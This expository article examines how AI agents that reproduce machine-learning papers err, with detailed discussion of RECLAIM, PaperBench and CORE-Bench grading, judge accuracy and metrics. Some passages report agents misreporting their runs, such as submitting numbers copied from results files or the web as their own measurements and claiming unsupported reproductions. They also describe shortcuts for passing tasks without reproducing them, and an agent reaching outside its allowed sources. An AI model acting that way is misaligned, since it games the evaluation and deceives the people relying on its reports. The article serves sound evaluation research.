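# False confirmations and false refutations by AI agents that reproduce machine-learning papers

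## What it means for an agent to confirm or refute a paper

Reproducing a machine-learning paper means obtaining its reported result again, either by running the released code or by writing new code from the paper's description of the method. Researchers have long done this by hand, and since about 2024 they have also tried giving the work to agents. An agent is a language model that can issue commands to a computer, read the output and decide on the next command, often for hours. An agent that attempts a reproduction, called a checker here, downloads what it needs, runs the experiment and gives a verdict of reproduced, not reproduced or inconclusive.

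Such verdicts matter more now that agents also produce research. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. Developers had released code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which an outsider needs to repeat a run. If people cannot check all this output themselves, the obvious alternative is to have another agent check it, and the kinds of errors that agent makes then matter a good deal.

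Authors define reproducibility differently. *Position* (2026), which argues for making machine-learning research easier to verify, follows the Association for Computing Machinery and uses "reproducibility" only when an independent team has the original code and data. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried the harder task of implementing papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 (63.5%), so failure was common well before agents attempted reproductions. Reproduction can also fail when the code is available. Arvan, Pina and Parde, cited in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), had open code and data for eight language-processing papers and reproduced a quarter of them.

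### One reproduction from start to finish

Suppose a paper reports that a new image classifier reaches 90.0% accuracy on a public test set, compared with 86.0% for the older method. Before any computing starts, someone has to pick the target, the specific number or finding that the checker must recover, in this case the 90.0%. Papers often contain dozens of numbers, so a checker that chose its target afterwards would have a good chance of finding one that matched. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) fixed one target for each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers before any agent ran. Each target came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. One target is a test accuracy of 79.42% on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images.

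The checker then builds the environment by installing the right library versions, finding the data and getting access to a graphics processor. Some attempts fail at this stage, and those that succeed still provide no evidence about the 90.0%. In a 2016 study, Collberg and Proebsting tried to run the code from 601 papers on computer systems. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) notes that they tested only whether the code would execute.

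Next, the checker runs the experiment. If the paper's training script was released, the checker can use it. Otherwise it has to write one, which is much harder. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) deleted functions from working research code and asked agents to replace them. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. Those results are for models of early 2025, but missing code still makes a large difference. The strongest agent that Salunkhe and colleagues tested in 2026 recovered the target for 41% of papers with code, data and trained weights available, and for 12% of papers without code. A checker short of time may also shrink the experiment, for example by training for two passes over the data instead of the hundred used in the paper. Such a toy-scale run might reach 71%, which is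 very weak evidence about whether the full experiment would reach the 90.0%.

Suppose the full run finishes at 89.4%. Training involves chance, so nobody expects exactly 90.0%, and the tolerance sets how far a result may be from the published number and still count as a match. Salunkhe and colleagues use the paper's own tolerance where it gives one and otherwise allow a relative difference of 5%, which for the invented paper is a range of 85.5% to 94.5%. The run at 89.4% passes, but so would one at 85.8%, which is worse than the older method and contradicts the claimed improvement. Salunkhe and colleagues avoid this for 21 of their 100 papers by setting a baseline that the run must beat. If the tolerance is very tight, an unlucky random seed is enough to make a sound paper fail.

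There is no standard test for whether a run reproduces a paper, so the same run can pass one test and fail another. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) ran each paper's code three times and computed a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result of a further run should fall. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and as a last resort accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

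Last, the checker compares its results with the paper's claims and returns a verdict. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for agents, prescribes much the same order. The agent identifies the claims, logs everything while reproducing them, and only then writes the conclusion.

### Two ways of being wrong

A verdict can be wrong about the paper in either direction.

| | The paper's result holds | The paper's result does not hold |
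|---|---|---|
| Verdict: "reproduced" | Correct confirmation | False confirmation |
| Verdict: "not reproduced" | False refutation | Correct refutation |

The table describes claim-level errors, which are errors about the paper. A checker can also make a run-level error by misstating what happened in its own run. One kind of error occurs without the other more often than one might expect. Suppose the checker misreads the paper's schedule for lowering the learning rate, gets 81.0%, and writes "not reproduced, 81.0%". This describes the run accurately, but it is a false refutation if the paper's claim is true.

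An agent can also misreport its run and still give the right verdict on the paper. For example, it might measure 81.0%, find 90.0% in a results file in the paper's repository, and submit 90.0% as its own measurement. The reported measurement is false, but "reproduced" may well be the right verdict. Salunkhe and colleagues put 9 of their 400 runs in a category of this kind.

They also compared the agents' own verdicts with those of a judge, a separate language model that graded each run from its logs and output files. An agent built on MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 reproductions and the judge accepted 10 of its runs, so at least 33 claims lacked support. The agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and the judge accepted 27, so it left at least eight successes unclaimed. This may be partly because some runs in the study returned no readable self-assessment. Better reporting would fix both problems,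 but not the error of the checker that misread the learning rate and then truthfully reported the outcome.

### Attempts that settle nothing

If a library fails to install, the agent never measures the model's accuracy. The proper verdict is "inconclusive", and it is a mistake to count the failure as a refutation. Suppose the odds that the paper is right are nine to one before the attempt. If the installation would have failed just as often for a wrong paper as for a right one, the odds are still nine to one afterwards.

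A messy release may be a weak sign that something is wrong with a paper, but Raff found no significant relation between whether authors had released their code and whether he could reproduce the paper independently. He also suggests analyzing how long reproduction takes, as medical statisticians analyze how long patients survive. On this view, an unsuccessful attempt that stops after an afternoon shows only that reproduction takes longer than an afternoon. One of Raff's successes took four and a half years of on-and-off work.

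Published labels do not always separate refutations from runs that produced no valid result. In Salunkhe and colleagues' scheme, the agent can answer "could not run", but the judge's "not reproduced" also covers runs that ran out of resources before producing a valid number. Four agents each tried to reproduce 100 peer-reviewed papers, for a total of 400 runs. Three failure categories cover 68 runs without a valid result from the intended experiment: 24 got stuck on installation problems, 13 never launched the experiment, and 31 failed before producing a number. Counting every run without an accepted reproduction as a refutation would give 327 refutations of the 100 papers.

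If evaluators exclude inconclusive cases from the count, an agent that gives up on every difficult case will look very accurate on the rest. They therefore have to report the number of abandoned attempts alongside the error rates.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a checker goes through 100 papers, 90 with results that hold and 10 with results that do not. It returns "reproduced" for 72 of the 90 and 4 of the 10, and "not reproduced" for the rest.

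The checker confirmed 4 of the 10 wrong results, or 40%, but those 4 make up only about 5% of its 76 confirmations. The first figure is more relevant to an editor who wants to keep bad papers out, and the second to a reader deciding whether to trust one confirmed paper. The checker also rejected 18 of the 90 sound results, or 20%, and those 18 make up three quarters of its 24 refutations. How far a single verdict can be trusted therefore depends on the base rate, the share of checked results that are wrong.

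Much of the research reports different quantities. Taking "reproduced" as the positive verdict, precision is the share of positive verdicts that are right, here 72 of 76, or 0.95. Recall is the share of the truly sound results that the checker confirmed, here 72 of 90, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With $TP$ for correct confirmations, $FP$ for false confirmations and $FN$ for false refutations,

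$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

which gives 144/166, or 0.87.

A program that prints "reproduced" for every paper without opening it gets a higher F1 than the checker. On the same 100 papers, it has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95, even though it confirms every wrong result in the set. This is possible because the F1 formula does not include correct refutations.

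The formula also weights $FP$ and $FN$ equally, so F1 doesn't show which error is more common. This makes it hard to interpret the F1 reported for the judge in Salunkhe and colleagues' study. Three people graded the 396 runs that started, one person per run, without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82, but the paper doesn't report precision or recall. The judge accepted 73 runs, and two hypothetical splits would both give an F1 of 0.82. If the human graders accepted 61 runs, including 55 of those 73, the judge made 18 false confirmations and rejected 6 sound runs. If they accepted 90, including 67 of the 73, the judge made 6 false confirmations and rejected 23 sound runs.

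### Where the correct verdict comes from

Measuring any of these quantities requires knowing the right answer for each paper. Researchers have obtained it in three ways, and each limits what a test can find.

The easiest way to test agents is to use only papers that are known to reproduce. Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from CodeOcean, a site that hosts runnable research code, and confirmed on their own machines that the code worked. If an agent then fails, the fault is its own, so the design is good at exposing the failures that lead to false refutations. It cannot expose a false confirmation of a paper, because "reproduced" is the right verdict for every paper in the set. Siegel and colleagues say that they were testing whether agents can obtain the code's output, and that they saw no need for irreproducible papers. If a bug in the code inflates the accuracy, the inflated number counts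 as the correct answer. The papers are also easier than most, since the code had to run in under 45 minutes and give stable results. Kim and colleagues likewise chose four papers that other researchers had already replicated, and scored agents against the output of the original code, in some cases with the training cut short.

Human reproducers report both successes and failures. Siegel and colleagues reviewed a 2022 reproducibility challenge and found that volunteers had fully reproduced 18 of 28 papers that came with code and data. Some of the other ten may still be correct, because people also produce false refutations. Raff contacted authors with questions about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the other 24. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) raises the possibility that authors who trusted their results were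 more willing to help, which would explain some of the gap. But if the authors' help explains even part of it, some of the papers whose authors did not reply were probably sound, and Raff lacked a detail he needed to reproduce them.

He thought so himself. He worked alone, never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster, and writes that he rarely suspected a result of being false. If an agent reproduced one of the 93 papers he couldn't, judging it against his record would count that as a false confirmation, even though the agent might have succeeded through better engineering. A paper could also count as one of his successes with up to a quarter of its claims unconfirmed.

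The remaining method is to audit the evidence from the run. The judge that Salunkhe and colleagues use traces each number to the command that produced it and can recompute a score from saved outputs, but it never repeats the experiment. It can therefore catch run-level errors such as a copied or invented figure, though it can miss some. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes work in which automated verifiers with access to execution logs caught nearly all the execution failures that researchers had planted, but fewer of the mismatches between paper and code. The misread learning rate is one such mismatch. A judge's verdict can also change when it grades the same work again. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a judge graded 135 submissions by research agents four times each. All four gradings agreed on 90.0% of individual items, and the main verdict changed between gradings for 11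 submissions.

An audit does not settle whether the paper itself is right. In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. Nobody had reproduced those papers by hand on the same machines, so Salunkhe and colleagues cannot tell whether the agent made a subtle mistake, the random seed or hardware shifted the result, or the published number is wrong.

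## PaperBench: how accurate the automated grader is

The reliability of an audit of a checker's run depends on how accurate the judge is. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built at OpenAI for a benchmark that measures how well agents can reproduce research from scratch. The paper tests the judge by comparing its grades with human grades of the same work.

### What the judge has to grade

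PaperBench consists of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all Spotlight or Oral presentations. An agent receives a paper with some clarifications from its authors and must write all the code itself. It may browse the web but may not open the authors' repository or any other known reproduction. Starace and colleagues searched the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses and gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that had used them.

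The agent has to submit a script that runs every experiment. When the agent stops, the evaluators copy its code to a fresh machine with a GPU and run the script there, so the agent gets no credit for numbers it left in a results file. They allowed each script up to 12 hours, but the average run took 5.5 minutes. Many scripts probably crashed early or ran only small versions of the experiments.

The judge then grades the code, the log and the output against a rubric, which is a tree of requirements. Two engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it, which took several weeks per paper. The judge marks only the leaves, the requirements at the ends of the branches, and each one either passes or fails. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per rubric. Of these, 3,674 concern whether the code implements a step correctly, 4,076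 whether the script executed a step, and only 566, about 7%, whether a result matches the paper.

### How leaf grades become a score

Each leaf is worth 0 or 1. The score of any requirement higher up is the weighted average of the scores directly below it,

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of the $i$-th requirement below and $w_i$ is the weight that the rubric's writers gave it. The number at the top of the tree is the replication score.

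The following rubric might be used for the invented classifier from the previous section, which reached 90.0% accuracy against 86.0% for the older method. Leaves within a branch have equal weight.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf | Grade | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier (2) | The code implements the architecture | Pass | 1/8 |
| | The code implements the learning-rate schedule | Pass | 1/8 |
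| | The script trains the classifier | Pass | 1/8 |
| | Accuracy is about 90% | Fail | 1/8 |
| Older method (1) | The code implements the method | Pass | 1/8 |
| | The script trains it | Pass | 1/8 |
| Comparison (1) | The new classifier wins by about 4 points | Fail | 1/4 |

The three branches score 0.75, 1 and 0, so the attempt's total is $(2 \times 0.75 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/4 = 0.625$, or 62.5%, even though it reproduced neither result. Starace and colleagues designed the rubric this way so that scores would rise gradually as agents improve. Nearly every agent would have scored zero on a rubric made only of result leaves.

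### The judge against human graders

PaperBench uses a language model as the grader because a person needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. The model grades one leaf requirement at a time. It receives the paper, the requirement and the submitted files. If the files are too long to read at once, it first ranks them by relevance and reads only the most relevant.

To test this procedure, Starace and colleagues collected partial reproductions of five papers, four from the benchmark and one from a small development set. They wrote some from scratch and made others by modifying the original authors' code. People then graded every leaf, and those grades counted as the correct answers. One reproduction was of a reinforcement-learning paper with 361 leaves, but Starace and colleagues don't report how many leaves the whole test contained.

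| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Random grades | $0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

PaperBench uses o3-mini as its grader, which scored an F1 of 0.83, within 0.01 of o1, at less than a tenth of the cost. This score is not directly comparable to the 0.82 that Salunkhe and colleagues report for their judge, because their judge gave one verdict on a whole run, while PaperBench's graded individual leaves of the rubric.

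PaperBench doesn't report whether the judge more often passed leaves that should have failed or failed leaves that should have passed. The judge's precision and recall are equal, but they are averages, so the two errors need not have been equally common, as they would be in a single pooled set of leaves. The judge may have been too lenient on one paper and too strict on another. The effect of averaging is visible in the row for GPT-4o-mini, where F1 is lower than both precision and recall, which is impossible for an F1 computed from a single set of counts.

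Accuracy also depends on the kind of leaf. The o3-mini judge had an F1 of 0.94 on results, 0.82 on execution and 0.72 on code. This makes sense, since comparing a number in a log with a number in a paper is much easier than telling whether several files of code implement the right method. So the judge is weakest on mistakes like the misread learning-rate schedule in the previous section. The low accuracy on code also makes cheating harder to detect, because the judge gets only the log and output files, not the source code, when it grades a result leaf. If a submission contained a program that wrote the published numbers into a results file during the fresh run, the judge would have to catch this on the code leaves. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes and call for tests with submissions designed to fool the judge.

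### Errors in a score and errors in a verdict

An item-level error rate can have quite different effects on a score and on a yes-or-no verdict. Let $s$ be the score an attempt deserves, $a$ the share of failed leaves that the judge wrongly passes, and $b$ the share of satisfied leaves that it wrongly fails, both counted by weight. The average score that the judge gives is then

$$E[\hat{s}] = s + a(1-s) - bs$$

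If the judge wrongly passed 17% of failed leaves and wrongly failed 17% of passed ones, in line with its overall accuracy of 0.83, it would on average score a true 50% as 50%, a true 20% as about 30%, and a true 90% as about 76%. Scores would also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 points for a rubric with 361 leaves and 4.5 points for one with 69, if errors are independent and all leaves count equally. Averaging over 20 papers reduces this variation but doesn't remove the shift in the average score.

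However, PaperBench's scores show that the judge can't be wrongly passing 17% of failed leaves in every submission. At that rate, even an agent that achieved nothing would score about 17%, but an agent built on o3-mini averaged 2.6%. False passes can therefore have added at most 2.6 points to its average score. Most of the failed leaves in these weak submissions were probably easy to grade, because the required code didn't exist. Grading is harder when an agent has written all the code but some of it is subtly wrong, so the judge may become less accurate as agents improve.

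A verdict on a whole paper requires a rule for which leaves must pass. A strict rule would count a paper as reproduced only if every result leaf passes. The median PaperBench rubric has 21 result leaves. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of satisfied leaves, independently of each other, a flawless reproduction would still score 95% on its result leaves on average. But it would pass all 21 only $0.95^{21} \approx 34\%$ of the time, and would otherwise be wrongly judged "not reproduced". Real errors are probably correlated, for example because the judge misreads one log file that several leaves depend on, which would make wrong verdicts less frequent. Basing the verdict on one decisive leaf avoids this accumulation of errors, but then a single wrong pass is enough for a false confirmation.

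Errors in opposite directions can cancel in a score and still produce a wrong verdict. In the rubric above, a judge might wrongly pass the comparison leaf, worth 1/4, and wrongly fail two code leaves worth 1/8 each. The score would still be 62.5%, but the grades would indicate that the new classifier beat the old one by the published margin. Similarly, across papers, one false confirmation and one false refutation leave the share of reproduced papers unchanged, but the verdict is wrong for both papers.

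### Why a partial score is not a verdict on the paper

The best agent in PaperBench's main experiment, published in April 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. It scored 35.4% on code leaves, 1.8% on execution leaves and 0.7% on result leaves. It wrote a fair amount of plausible code but recovered almost none of the findings, so the overall score doesn't mean that it reproduced a fifth of the papers.

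A low score also doesn't count against the papers. Starace and colleagues recruited people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, and 8.9% on result leaves. The people ran out of time, so their low score on result leaves is not evidence that most of the results in those papers are false.

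PaperBench instructs its judge to treat the paper as the ground truth, so the benchmark cannot detect a claim-level error. Its papers are also less likely to contain false results than the literature at large. PaperBench excluded papers that lacked the detail needed for a reproduction, and it went ahead with only the 20 authors, out of 42 contacted, who agreed to help.

Even the original code might not get full marks, because Starace and colleagues found that the original papers' repositories were often incomplete or contained bugs. One o3-mini agent scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three runs on the same paper, so a single attempt is weak evidence of an agent's ability on a given paper.

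Scores have risen since then, but it's hard to say by how much. In June 2026 the PaperBench leaderboard on LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed a single model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%. It's unclear from the site whether this is a score on the full benchmark or on Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that skips the fresh run and grades only the code leaves. With the same agent design, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its two scores were only weakly correlated (0.48). If 63.5% is a Code-Dev score, the line that Starace and colleagues fitted to o1's results would predict about 34% on the full benchmark, though a line fitted to one model from 2024 is a poor guide to newer ones.

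The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a newer model, states that it uses the Code-Dev variant for all 20 papers, with no GPU and a limit of 12 hours per task. Its judge is GLM-5.3, which was not among the five models that Starace and colleagues tested, so the F1 of 0.83 does not measure the accuracy of these grades. Code-Dev also skips the fresh run of the agent's code, so the grades do not show whether any published result was reproduced.

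### Newer judges and longer records

By 2026 much stronger models were available as judges. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 of them on 2,458 items. Each item pairs an agent's output with one requirement and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a long research report. In the other 843 it is the full record of a coding agent's session, averaging about 49,000 tokens (word fragments). For the coding items, the judge must search a long technical record for evidence, much as it would when grading a reproduction, but the requirements concern matters such as whether the agent read a file before editing it, not whether it reproduced a paper.

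The reported scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of satisfied requirements that the judge passes and the share of unsatisfied requirements that it fails. This measure suits the coding items because most of them are satisfied (698, against 145 that are not). A judge that passed every coding item would have an ordinary accuracy of 83% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, reached 94.7%, and the best judge of coding sessions, GPT-5.4, reached 89.4%. GLM-5.1, an earlier model in the same line as the judge in the Sage report, reached 80.8% on coding sessions.

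The best available judge has an error rate of about 10%, and people do little better. Two groups of annotators independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the disagreements and settled the final labels. Against these final labels, the two groups averaged 90.5% on coding sessions, about one point above GPT-5.4. The PaperBench test uses human grades as the correct answers, so human mistakes may also account for some of the disagreement there.

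Peng and colleagues also found that judges sometimes accepted partial evidence as meeting a whole requirement, and sometimes added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. In a reproduction, the first error would produce false confirmations and the second false refutations. The balance differed by model and task. On coding sessions, GPT-5.4 was strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge's leniency on one kind of work carries over to another.

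A common remedy for unreliable judges is to ask the same model several times and take the majority answer. This helps only if the model is usually right about an item. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time, but if the chance is 30%, the majority is right only 22% of the time. Peng and colleagues observed both effects in GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A single answer was usually wrong on about a fifth of the coding items, and accuracy on those items fell from 10.5% with one vote to zero with nine. A panel of different models might do better, since three of the leading judges shared only about a fifth of their errors on coding sessions, but the voting experiment used only repeated answers from one model.

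Grading several requirements in one call saves money but can reduce accuracy. GLM-5.1 lost 35.4 points on coding sessions when it graded five requirements at once. PaperBench's judge avoids this by grading the leaves of the rubric, which are its individual requirements, one at a time. Starace and colleagues tried merging the lower leaves into larger items, which cut the cost tenfold with little loss on one submission, but the results were unsatisfactory in other cases.

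*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had scientists check a judge's work more directly. In this benchmark, agents write follow-ups to existing scientific papers, and a judge built on GPT-6 Astra grades them against rubrics that the original papers' authors helped to write. For the check, these scientists each read three follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent had written them. Lee and colleagues split the scientists' responses into separate criticisms and checked whether the rubric covered each one and whether the judge agreed with it.

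| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed, of those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the goal of the follow-up? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% |
| Is it near the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% |

The reference is a list of criticisms, so the comparison mostly shows whether the judge missed faults that a scientist had found. A judge that failed every item would also get the apparently perfect result in the first row. The table therefore provides evidence about false passes but little about false fails. In the second row, the judge disagreed with about 21 of 125 covered criticisms. A specialist considered these faults major, and an automated check would have let them through, even with one of the strongest models of 2026 as the judge.

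Lee and colleagues also compared how consistently two judges rated individual items and whole submissions, having each judge grade the same 52 submissions four times. The judge built on Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same rating all four times on 94.9% of the items about the scientific task, compared with 89.7% for GPT-6 Astra. But it gave the same overall grade all four times to only 57.7% of the submissions, compared with 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra. A submission had to pass every item in a category, so one changed rating could change the overall grade. Claude changed fewer ratings, but its changes more often fell on items that decided the overall grade, while GPT-6 Astra's tended to fall on submissions that had already failed for other reasons.

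## CORE-Bench: failures on papers known to reproduce

CORE-Bench, which Siegel and colleagues at Princeton released in September 2024, tests whether agents can run a paper's existing code, an easier job than writing it from scratch, as PaperBench requires. The agent gets the paper's code and data, runs the code, and answers questions about the output, such as what test accuracy a neural network reached after ten passes over the data. A short program, not a language model, grades the answers by comparing them with the output Siegel's group got from running the same code.

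The 90 papers come from computer science (37), social science (28) and medicine (25). Each paper appears at three difficulty levels, making 270 tasks. The questions are the same at every level, but the agent gets less help at the harder ones. The table shows the launch scores on the 45 papers that Siegel and colleagues held back for testing. Both agents used OpenAI's GPT-4o. AutoGPT is a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent is a version of it with hints for these tasks.

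| Level | What the agent receives | AutoGPT | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 35.6% | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code, a file that builds the right software environment, and instructions for running it | 37.8% | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code, the data and a README file | 6.7% | 21.5% |

Only the Hard level requires a full reproduction, and all the later results are for that level. GPT-4o often failed there because it kept trying to install the same library until its budget ran out. The Easy scores are more surprising, because CORE-Agent failed 40% of those tasks even though it had nothing to run. In one, it needed a p-value from a particular plot but opened two other plots and answered from those. A checker that made this mistake after a correct run would report a mismatch that doesn't exist.

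### How the grader compares numbers

The grader accepts any answer inside the 95% prediction interval from Siegel and colleagues' three runs of the code,

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the runs, $s$ is their standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs. With three runs, $t$ is 4.30, so the interval is roughly the mean plus or minus five standard deviations. If the invented classifier from the first section reached 89.8%, 90.1% and 90.3%, the grader would accept anything from 88.8% to 91.3%.

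However, only 17 of the 181 questions have answers that vary between runs. For the others, $s$ is zero and the interval is a single point, so an answer that differs even in the tenth decimal place is marked wrong.

The interval is also centred on the code's output, not on the number in the paper, so the agent never has to notice when the two differ. An agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass the task.

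### What follows from using only working papers

Siegel and colleagues started from the 5,090 packages of code and data on CodeOcean. They kept papers whose code ran with a simple command, labelled its results clearly and gave nearly the same numbers each time. One rejected package printed a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. It had no single correct answer to grade against, though it would have been a good test of a checker's judgement.

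As the first section explained, a test on papers known to reproduce can expose failures that would lead to false refutations, but not those that would lead to false confirmations. In practice, many papers do not reproduce. Siegel and colleagues' survey of earlier work lists 1,008 finance studies with code and data, 484 of which did not fully reproduce.

The agents in CORE-Bench also don't return verdicts, only answers, and CORE-Agent was instructed to make its best guess when unsure and never to refuse a task. A failed task can therefore mean that the agent got a wrong number, which might lead a checker to a false refutation, or that it got no number, in which case the right verdict would be "inconclusive".

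### The regrading of Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025 the Princeton group reported that Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's newest model, scored 42% on the Hard level. They had run it in CORE-Agent, which had by then been rebuilt on a different software library. CORE-Agent is a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and passes it the results of its commands. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, and it scored 78% (35 of 45 tasks). He also told the group that some of the ten failures looked like grading errors.

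Kapoor (2025) reports in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that reviewers found grading problems in eight tasks and accepted the agent's answer on all eight. They dropped a ninth task because its code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. This left 42 correct answers out of 44, or 95%. The agent's two real failures were an unresolved conflict between software packages and a misidentified result.

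These totals imply that the program marked seven or eight of the 42 reproductions that the reviewers accepted as wrong (17% or 19%), depending on how it scored the dropped task. Some answers failed because of tiny rounding differences in results that never vary, so the interval has no width. In other cases, the question allowed more than one reading, or the agent used a valid method that nobody had expected. When the best agents scored around 20%, hardly any got far enough to run into these problems.

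None of the corrections Kapoor describes turned a pass into a failure, which is expected because suspicious failures prompted the review. The 95% could therefore still include passes the agent hadn't earned. The official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score only for this entry. It still lists the second-placed agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its automatic score of 62.2%, so the gap between the two is partly due to a difference in grading.

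### What a fuller review found

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, reviewed passes as well as failures. They had language models search the agents' logs for signs of trouble, and people then read every failed task and every task the models had flagged. They found errors in 15 of the 45 Hard tasks.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejects valid answers | 7 | The agent reports an unrounded accuracy from a text file, and the answer key has the rounded value from a figure |
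| The task has no obtainable or stable answer | 4 | A dataset is no longer online |
| The question is unclear or wrong | 3 | It asks for the best accuracy on "a test dataset" without saying which |
| The answer key is wrong | 1 | The question asks for the highest value on an axis, and the key has the lowest |

An agent could fail any of these tasks without making a mistake. In 20 tasks, including four that also had one of these errors, an agent could get the answer without actually reproducing the result. Nadgir and colleagues found problems in 31 of the 45 tasks, removed 16 of them and repaired the other 15. They also added 10 new tasks, so CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39. They changed the grading program to allow small rounding differences and, for some questions, to accept several answers.

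People who check ordinary papers will meet some of the same problems. One task had given the same answer in all three original runs. Several agents later failed it without any visible error, so the group ran the code twice more and found that the answer varies from run to run. In another case, the code gave a different true positive rate under Python 3.12 and current libraries than under Python 3.6, which the original runs had used. An agent that ran the paper's code faithfully on a modern machine would get a number that didn't match, even though the agent had made no mistake and the paper's claim could still be correct. So even papers that people had carefully confirmed were "known to reproduce" only at a particular time and in a particular software environment.

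### Right answers without a reproduction

The simplest shortcut is to read a results file that the authors left in the repository. Other shortcuts depend on how the question is worded. The answer to one question was the number of counter-arguments about methods that the authors had offered in defence of an earlier study, which an agent could find by counting the rows marked "TRUE" in a spreadsheet. The answer to another was the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess without drawing the plot because the plotting library assigns colours in a fixed order.

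On CORE-Bench these shortcuts lead to correct answers because every paper in the set reproduces. If a paper's code didn't give the published number, an agent that read the number from a file and never ran the code would return a false confirmation. Salunkhe and colleagues put runs that copied a number from the supplied files in a separate category, but CORE-Bench's scoring program checks only the final answer and would give such a run full marks.

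Nadgir and colleagues removed or rewrote the tasks with shortcuts. They didn't change tasks where the agent had run only the code it needed, since it had still computed the answer. The figure of 20 is the number of tasks where a shortcut existed, so it doesn't measure how often agents took one.

Agents can also take a shortcut by looking up the answer online. In 2024 an agent searched for its own task on CodeOcean and tried to create an account there, so Siegel and colleagues blocked the site in the released version of the test software. In the 2026 tests the agents had full access to the web. GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent found that the links to its data led to a nonexistent folder. It could have repaired the links, but it searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted one of those. The grader marked it wrong only because the agent had copied the number for a different experimental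 condition. If it had copied the right one, it would have passed without running anything. Nadgir and colleagues say their log analysis is not exhaustive and they expect to find more faults.

### Accuracy after the corrections

The scores stayed high on the corrected tasks. Nadgir and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on v1.1. One got every task right, and five others missed one task each, scoring 97.4%. The newest models in the test were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and stronger ones have come out since. The table shows how much the scores depended on the scaffold.

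| Model | Scaffold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CORE-Agent | 100% |
| | Claude Code | 92.3% |
| | OpenCode | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning effort | Codex CLI | 94.9% |
| | CORE-Agent | 51.3% |

GPT-5.4 failed 19 of the 39 tasks with the CORE-Agent scaffold, but all 19 were solved with at least one other scaffold. The failures are therefore very weak evidence about whether the papers reproduce. Someone who ran only this model and scaffold and treated every failure as a refutation would have rejected almost half of a set of papers known to reproduce.

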